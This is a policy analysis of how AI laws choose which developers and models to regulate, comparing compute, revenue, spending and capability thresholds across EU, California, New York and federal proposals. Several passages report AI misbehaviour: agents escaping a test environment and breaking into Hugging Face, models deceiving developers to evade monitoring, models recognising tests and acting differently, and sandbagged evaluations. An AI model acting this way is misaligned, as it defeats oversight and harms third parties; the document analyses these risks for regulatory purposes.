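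Erben and colleagues made the most detailed case for raising the threshold to 10^26. One of them, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They would review the threshold twice a year. They also say it need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate dangerous models that fall below it.

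That was a reasonable position in 2025, when the leading models seemed certain to need more and more compute. It is weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that some of its state-of-the-art models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If the threshold were 10^26, the law would no longer presume that those models have high-impact capabilities. Anthropic would still have to notify the Commission if they met the capability test, but that test has no official benchmarks. If Anthropic disputed their status, about 40 people would have to build a case for each model under Annex XIII.

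A better way to exempt harmless models would be to keep the 10^25 threshold and make the presumption of systemic risk easier to contest. Providers could submit their arguments after training, when they have test results, and apply again once newer models have clearly surpassed theirs. French and German companies with middling models would benefit, and the most capable efficient models would stay covered. The staged notifications that Erben and colleagues propose would give providers a natural time to submit new evidence. But Article 52 ties the arguments to the original notification, and the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act but not that procedure.

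## Adding company size to compute in US state and federal proposals

Most US laws and bills on advanced AI combine a compute threshold with a company-size condition, so a start-up and a company with billions in sales have different duties even if they train similar models. The EU, by contrast, does not consider the developer's size when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

### California's two-part test

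California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The California Department of Technology reproduces the law's definitions of two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

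Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the Office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Smaller developers have some duties because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He had complained that the bill did not protect against risks from small developers. Senator Scott Wiener therefore wrote the new bill to require transparency reports from all frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

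The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before the legislature. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly gave the lower figure, which was meant to spare smaller start-ups. Anthropic supported the exemption, arguing that small companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

Revenue is easy to check but can be a poor measure of a developer's resources. Suppose a laboratory raises $4 billion from investors, has $200 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not need a safety framework, even though the stated aim of the statute's definition is to reach "well-resourced" developers. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model, even if it had never sold any AI.

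### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three use 10^26, so a developer can usually apply the same compute test in each state. However, New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives it 15 days.

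New York first measured company size by spending on compute. An earlier version of its bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, including at least one model that cost more than $5 million. The laboratory with $4 billion from investors would have met that test once its training bills passed $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 brought New York into line with California. This simplified compliance but removed a condition that was better at identifying rich laboratories with few customers.

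US bills also define catastrophic risk by similar levels of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

### The case for regulating companies

Under SB 53, a company's size matters only after one of its models has passed the compute threshold. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a trigger based on the company itself, such as its yearly spending on AI. They would keep some rules based on models and uses, but give them less weight. Many of the duties would also concern the company's procedures and activities rather than the features of each model.

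This fits how large AI developers work. A company protects all its models with the same security team, so a thief who gets into its network may be able to steal several. It also uses unreleased models for its own research, and a rule that applies on release would not cover them. A spending trigger would also keep covering a company that learned to train better models with less compute. Under SB 53, a developer that spent $5 billion a year but kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would not be a frontier developer.

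The most serious objection to a spending trigger is that a small company can build a dangerous model. It might distil a larger company's model or train a specialised biology model for a few million dollars. Supervising the biggest spenders may give the government some warning of such models, but it puts no duties on the small company. A law with a spending trigger therefore also needs a trigger for small developers of dangerous models, which is a reason to keep some rules based on models and uses.

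Spending is also harder to define than revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts everything a company pays for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however its accountants record it. That prevents some accounting tricks, but a company just below the limit could cross it by spending more on security. A carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software would also meet a test based on spending alone. Adding a compute condition for general-purpose models could exclude the carmaker, and LawAI similarly recommends combining compute thresholds with exemptions and tiered duties.

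Companies might also divide their work to stay small on paper. Counting affiliates together deals with subsidiaries, but not with independent contractors.

Spending on AI research seems a better way than revenue to identify companies at the frontier. Revenue is mainly useful for deciding which companies can afford to comply.

### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in effect for about half a year when OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A developer has to report an event only if it involves a model above the compute threshold and counts as a critical safety incident, and either condition could explain the state's position.

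The text of SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
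- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke does not count.

The break-in looks like a loss of control, but a computer intrusion at a site for sharing models is unlikely to injure anyone. It also seems far from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth category is less clear, because lawyers could argue that OpenAI had to report the break-in if the agents deceived its staff or monitoring software to get out. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were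 reportable, possibly for this reason.

Setting the deception category aside, the table shows what would have happened under different versions of the law.

| Compute threshold | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | Any loss of control counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | No report | Report if a model involved exceeded 10^26 |
| 10^25 | No report | Report if a model involved exceeded 10^25 |

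Lowering the compute threshold alone would have made no difference. Changing the definition of harm might have been enough, depending on how much compute OpenAI had used to train the models. The FRONTIER Act makes this change. It keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 but counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

The public record therefore supports the view that the law excluded the incident because of how it defines harm. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited the incident as an example of what a 10^26 threshold can miss, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. They may have been below the threshold, in which case either the threshold or the definition of harm would have been enough to exclude the incident.

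Wiener's criticism also concerns the definition. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold and added a condition on training cost, so it can't have covered more models than SB 53. If SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, it must be because its rules on incidents were broader.

### California's two reviews

In November 2026, Newsom's administration published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with dozens of recommendations for the legislature. They include baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models, both of which were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Newsom still says the veto was the right decision at the time. In early December, he said he would issue an executive order to start the administrative work before the legislature passed the resulting bills.

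The other review is a permanent part of SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider five factors:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
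2. The views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell, before it trains or releases a model, that the law will cover it.
4. How simple the test is to apply.
5. Whether people outside the company can verify the result.

These factors mostly favour California's existing compute and revenue tests. A company knows its planned compute and last year's revenue before it starts training. The weakness of a compute test is that outsiders have difficulty verifying the figure. A spending test would have the same problem, because few companies publish what they spend on frontier research. Revenue is the easiest to verify, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

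The five factors don't include how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The department can still consider this, because it must also assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes. But it can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature would have to enact.

A bigger problem is that the review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the department could recommend a lower compute threshold every year without fixing the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. The department also limited its first review to public comments received before 1 June 2026, the month before the break-in.

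*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that the state needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

### The December 2026 bills

California legislators introduced 21 AI measures on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. Two of them would change which developers face strict rules. The California attorney general co-sponsors both, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the bills. Mowshowitz, who supports the bills, thinks they implement the Newsom administration's report and go further than it in places.

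AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's bill, would rewrite SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 operations. It would also place independent evaluators inside AI companies and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, as a catastrophic risk. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would lower the harm threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, let a state agency shut down models in an emergency, and require companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

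AB 1 would therefore close both possible gaps in that case. The new disclosure rule matters most, because even a threshold of one death or serious injury would not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The lower compute threshold would help with the separate problem of efficient models. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would cover about three times as many models at the end of 2026 as a threshold of 10^26 would. The number of companies covered would probably rise by less, since large developers train several models each. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's revenue condition, the small developers it adds will have only the lighter duties.

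SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is closer to the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. It would create a category of "very large frontier developer" for companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

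The duties are much heavier than those in SB 53 because the bill aims to slow AI development. From 1 April 2027, a very large frontier developer could use only a set share of its compute for frontier research. It would also have to wait a set period after finishing a frontier model before using that model to automate such research. The bill does not yet specify either figure.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they identify several ways around it. The bill counts research spending only on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spends $2.5 billion a year on AI research, with $900 million going to these models and $1.6 billion to smaller ones, would fall $100 million short of the spending condition. The waiting period also covers only models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with a newer, more efficient model below that threshold.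 Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising this exemption.

They also worry that a large developer could let a start-up do research with its models and get the results back. The start-up's compute would not count toward the developer's limit. Each developer could also choose how to measure its own operations, and no independent party would have to verify its reports until October 2028.

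SB 27 shows how much the effect of a company-based trigger depends on how it is written. Counting only work on models above 10^25 operations toward the $1 billion exempts carmakers and other firms that do other kinds of AI work, but it reintroduces the weakness of compute thresholds that company-based regulation is meant to avoid. A better rule might count all of a company's research on general-purpose models toward the $1 billion, whatever their size, and still require one model above 10^25. The start-up problem would need a separate rule on contractors.

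### The federal drafts

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it both had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in this top tier. Companies in the tier must pay a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

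The same commentary welcomes the new spending figures. An earlier draft used only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties. The fix is only partial, because a large developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions. A laboratory that spends $10 billion but earns less than $50 million over three years still isn't a large developer, although it would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

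The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. When setting them, the department must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, combines its proposed threshold of 10^25 with conditions on company size. It would cover only companies that either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists these companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

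In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the model’s developer. Outside evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but praises its provisions on security and containment failures. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the criticism.

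### Would the federal draft reach start-ups?

David Sacks, by contrast, criticised the draft as too broad. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reported that he then complained about the costs to smaller developers on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation.

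Anthropic's size conditions would exempt start-ups, but whether the bill does depends on its definitions, since a court would apply those and not the June framework. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describes the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. He also says, in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants. If the translation is faithful, the framework's conditions show how far the bill would reach.

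The table applies four tests to four invented companies whose yearly figures stay the same for three years. All their research spending goes to models above 10^25 FLOP. "Basic" means a company would have only the lighter duties.

| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | SB 27 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP model, $60 million AI revenue, $100 million research | None | None | None | None |
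| Software company: 2 × 10^25 FLOP model, $600 million AI revenue, $150 million research | None | None | None | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product: 3 × 10^26 FLOP model, $10 million revenue, $2 billion research | Basic | Basic | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient laboratory: 6 × 10^25 FLOP model, $4 billion AI revenue, $3 billion research | None | None | Covered | Covered |

A compute threshold of 10^25 alone would cover all four companies, so Sacks would be right about a bill with no size conditions. Anthropic's conditions exempt the start-up. They also make his argument about costs much weaker, because the rules would burden the largest companies but not their smaller rivals.

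The software company supports Sacks's argument better. Its model would have cost about $6 million to train by the end of 2026, based on Heim and Koessler's price estimates adjusted for cheaper computing. It used a fiftieth of the compute that Sacks attributes to the leading models. The company is covered because it sells a lot of AI products, which is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is. Given those sales, it can probably afford to comply.

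The word "eventually" also matters, because more companies could cross the revenue threshold over time. A start-up with $60 million in AI revenue that doubled its sales every year would pass $500 million in just over three years. As more ordinary software includes AI, "AI-related revenue" could come to mean most of a software company's sales. Many such companies could afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the compute condition would exclude only those that chose not to train their own large model. Even so, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups never reach $500 million in revenue and many build on other companies' models.

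Congress could address the reasonable part of Sacks's objection by dropping the revenue condition and keeping the research spending condition. That would exempt the software company while still covering both laboratories. Congress could also adjust the dollar amount for inflation and define which research counts. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would exempt the software company too, but it would also exempt the efficient laboratory, which spends $3 billion a year on frontier research.

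## Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability threshold triggers duties once tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone grow a virus or break into a hospital's computers. A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply with a rule, and training compute indicates the size of a training run, but neither shows whether a model has such an ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that capability thresholds are the most common kind in AI developers' own safety frameworks, which set out how the developers will handle severe risks.

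### Building a capability threshold

To build a capability threshold, drafters have to name a harm, describe the ability that would make it likely, choose a test, set a pass mark and attach duties. For help with biological weapons, the result might look like this:

1. The harm is an attack with a known pathogen that kills more than 50 people.
2. The ability is guiding people with only basic technical training through steps at which they would otherwise fail.
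3. The test follows a method that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, describes. Novices carry out a simulation of the core steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much access raises the success rate.
4. The pass mark is a rise of 10 percentage points.
5. A developer whose model reaches the pass mark must protect it against theft, block dangerous requests and show outside reviewers that both measures work before release.

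Suppose 200 novices attempt the simulation, half of them with the model. Eight of the 100 without it complete the simulation, as do 24 of the 100 with it. The rise of 16 points is above the 10-point pass mark, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 26 points. The true rise could well be above 10 points but could also be below it, so a cautious rule would apply the duties and one that required proof would not. With the same completion rates, testing 400 people in each group would narrow the interval to about 11 to 21 points, at four times the cost. Both rules would then apply the duties.

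The pass mark must also specify whether the rise is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% makes success five times as likely but adds only 4 percentage points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. "Significant help to novices" does not meet that standard, but "a rise of at least 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, over novices who have only a search engine" comes close.

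### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives examples from older industries. US aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. For any one plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

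The paper's authors, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. An invented calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model enables a biological attack. It estimates that five groups of novices a year would try, and that 1 in 500 of those able to complete the simulation would succeed in reality. The added risk is roughly:

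attempts × rise in success rate × chance of real success = 5 × 0.16 × 0.002 = 0.0016

That risk is above the limit of 0.001, so the developer needs safeguards. Safeguards that stopped half the attempts would reduce the risk to 0.0008. The pass mark is a rise of 10 points, because the same formula gives a risk of 0.001 at that level.

This method depends on uncertain estimates. If 20 groups would try instead of five, the pass mark falls to 2.5 points, and nobody knows which number of groups is right. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a company required to stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. But they argue that setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to rationalise whatever risk a finished model poses. Regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit,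 since doing so involves weighing harm to the public against benefits and costs.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would go further by eventually letting independent assessors enforce a maximum risk directly. They give the example of requiring a company to incur less than a 1% risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe each month. Under that limit, the risk over a year could reach 11%, which no aviation or nuclear regulator would contemplate. They think direct enforcement is the ideal system if a government runs it well, but concede that the assessments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

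### What companies have promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, so thresholds might not be comparable across companies.

The companies also promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, all from signatories. It is harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks than whether they have published them, because each company usually runs the decisive tests and interprets the results itself.

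The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases the lower danger level for each subject in their 2025 editions. The companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed since.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
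| Hacking | No formal threshold | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Amounts to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Substantially speeds up AI progress compared with the past |

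The entries on biological weapons are similar but use different baselines. If older chatbots already give novices a lot of help, a new model might add little to what people can find today but a great deal to what they could find in 2021. The model would then reach OpenAI's level, which uses the 2021 baseline, but might not reach a level that uses today's tools as the baseline. Google DeepMind's definition also depends on expected harm, so it includes an element of a risk threshold.

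The definitions for AI research cannot be matched to one another. Anthropic's is based on replacing a worker, OpenAI's on assisting one, and Google DeepMind's on the speed of progress. A model that doubles every engineer's output but can't work alone for a week might reach OpenAI's level but not Anthropic's. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's would depend on how the engineers used the time it saved.

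California's SB 53 leaves these differences in place because it lets each company define the capability thresholds in its own framework. The state can therefore hold two companies to different standards for the same capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single score that works for every model would avoid the problem of matching definitions. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues assumed that each model has one number for its capability, c, and that each benchmark has one for its difficulty, d, and another for its slope, s, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-curve:

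score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

With GPT-4.5's capability of 2.09 and GPT-5's of 2.65, the formula gives these scores for two invented benchmarks with a slope of 3:

| Model | Easier benchmark (d = 2) | Harder benchmark (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 26% |

In practice, the researchers start with the scores and find the values of c, d and s that fit them best. Once they know how hard each benchmark is, they can rank a model that was tested on only some of them. If a new model scored 26% on the harder benchmark and was tested on no others, the method would rank it level with GPT-5.

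The index takes little effort to calculate because it reuses existing results, and it can keep rising as people add harder benchmarks. Anthropic used its own version, with internal and public benchmarks, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Lifland and colleagues suggest the index as a measure for regulators, ideally with some private benchmarks so that developers can't train for them.

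A general capability score would be imprecise as a legal threshold. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the model's true score could be above or below 155. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise for benchmarks without improving their models more generally, and that scores depend on how people run the tests. A general score also cannot replace the biological test above, because a model could be average overall but excellent at virology.

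### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Perplexity is another single number, which testers calculate from a model's predictions and not from its answers. They give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between about three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. The natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.15, is the loss used in scaling laws.

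In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and argued for making perplexity a shared measure. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

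On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

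The case for perplexity is that it covers a broad range of abilities, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Such a warning seems urgent because loss has recently been falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models on unseen text from its own codebase in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

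In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four, so laboratories that want a limit in that range have little time to agree on one.

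But the trend may be less dramatic than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen text. Loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so anyone watching loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress.

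### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with loss figures for his own company's models. The table shows some of the figures he used, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
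| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares the same models and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

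The table also shows why one loss limit can't yet apply to both companies. Claude's far lower figures don't mean that it predicts text far better, because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.225 for both. That fixes the units, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could easily assemble a shared dataset.

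Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer can change how it ends the pre-training run, or train for a somewhat different objective, and get a worse loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing, but to lower a capability score it has to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick at once. It is harder to judge a case where a company has an honest reason to change its training objective and the change happens to make its loss look worse.

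Kaplan's last objection is that capping pre-training would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. He considers that more dangerous, because a flaw in how one task awards points can teach a model to cheat more widely. He offers as evidence automated audits of four Claude models that had similar training after pre-training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed.

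Pre-training also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is greater, so it would be unwise to cap pre-training and leave reinforcement learning unwatched, or the reverse.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that if laboratories keep inventing better training methods but cannot use them, the unused methods will accumulate. A thief could take them, or a company that left the agreement could use them all at once and quickly make up for the lost progress. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay would provide more time.

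Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and to add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Researchers would also wait some days before using a newly trained model to develop more capable AI. California's SB 27 would require this delay of the biggest developers.

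The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, since OpenAI's proposal already mentions "other measurements". The most useful point for regulators may be Kaplan's passing remark that loss is "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute", quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run.

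### Why test results can mislead

Capability tests come late, so staff may already be using an untested model for research. In early December 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models, the oldest from August. The best scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. A law that required tests only before release would not yet have applied to any of them.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the publicly available one. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. A legal threshold of 177 would separate them, although the difference might come entirely from the testing. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may likewise mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, and an attacker with several months may do better. A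 regulator could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for testing, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the hours of expert work.

A developer that wants to avoid duties has a reason to try less hard to draw out its model's abilities in tests, or to train the model to refuse or fail the test questions. Private questions and outside testers help prevent the second tactic only if the testers can also examine a version of the model without safety training. Models may create a similar problem on their own if they recognise a test and behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested.

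Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

When models fail a quick virology quiz, a regulator can reasonably conclude that they won't be much use to a novice. Once the quiz is saturated, with every leading model passing, it can no longer show that any of them falls below a danger threshold. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since knowing facts is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. The regulator then needs slower and more expensive tests, such as the trial with 200 novices, just as companies are releasing models faster.

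### Compute first, then tests

These weaknesses are the reason to combine the two kinds of trigger. In the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler favour, training compute is used only to select models for testing, and the test results determine the developer's duties. A strict version would require a developer whose model failed the tests to have the matching safeguards in place before anyone outside the testing team used the model.

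How well this works depends on both stages. Four of the ten invented models described earlier are dangerous. Three of those four used more than 10^25 FLOP, and two used more than 10^26. Suppose the tests identify a dangerous model 80% of the time.

| Compute filter | Dangerous models tested | Identified on average | Identified if the tests were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 of 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
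| 10^25 | 3 of 4 | 2.4 | 3 |
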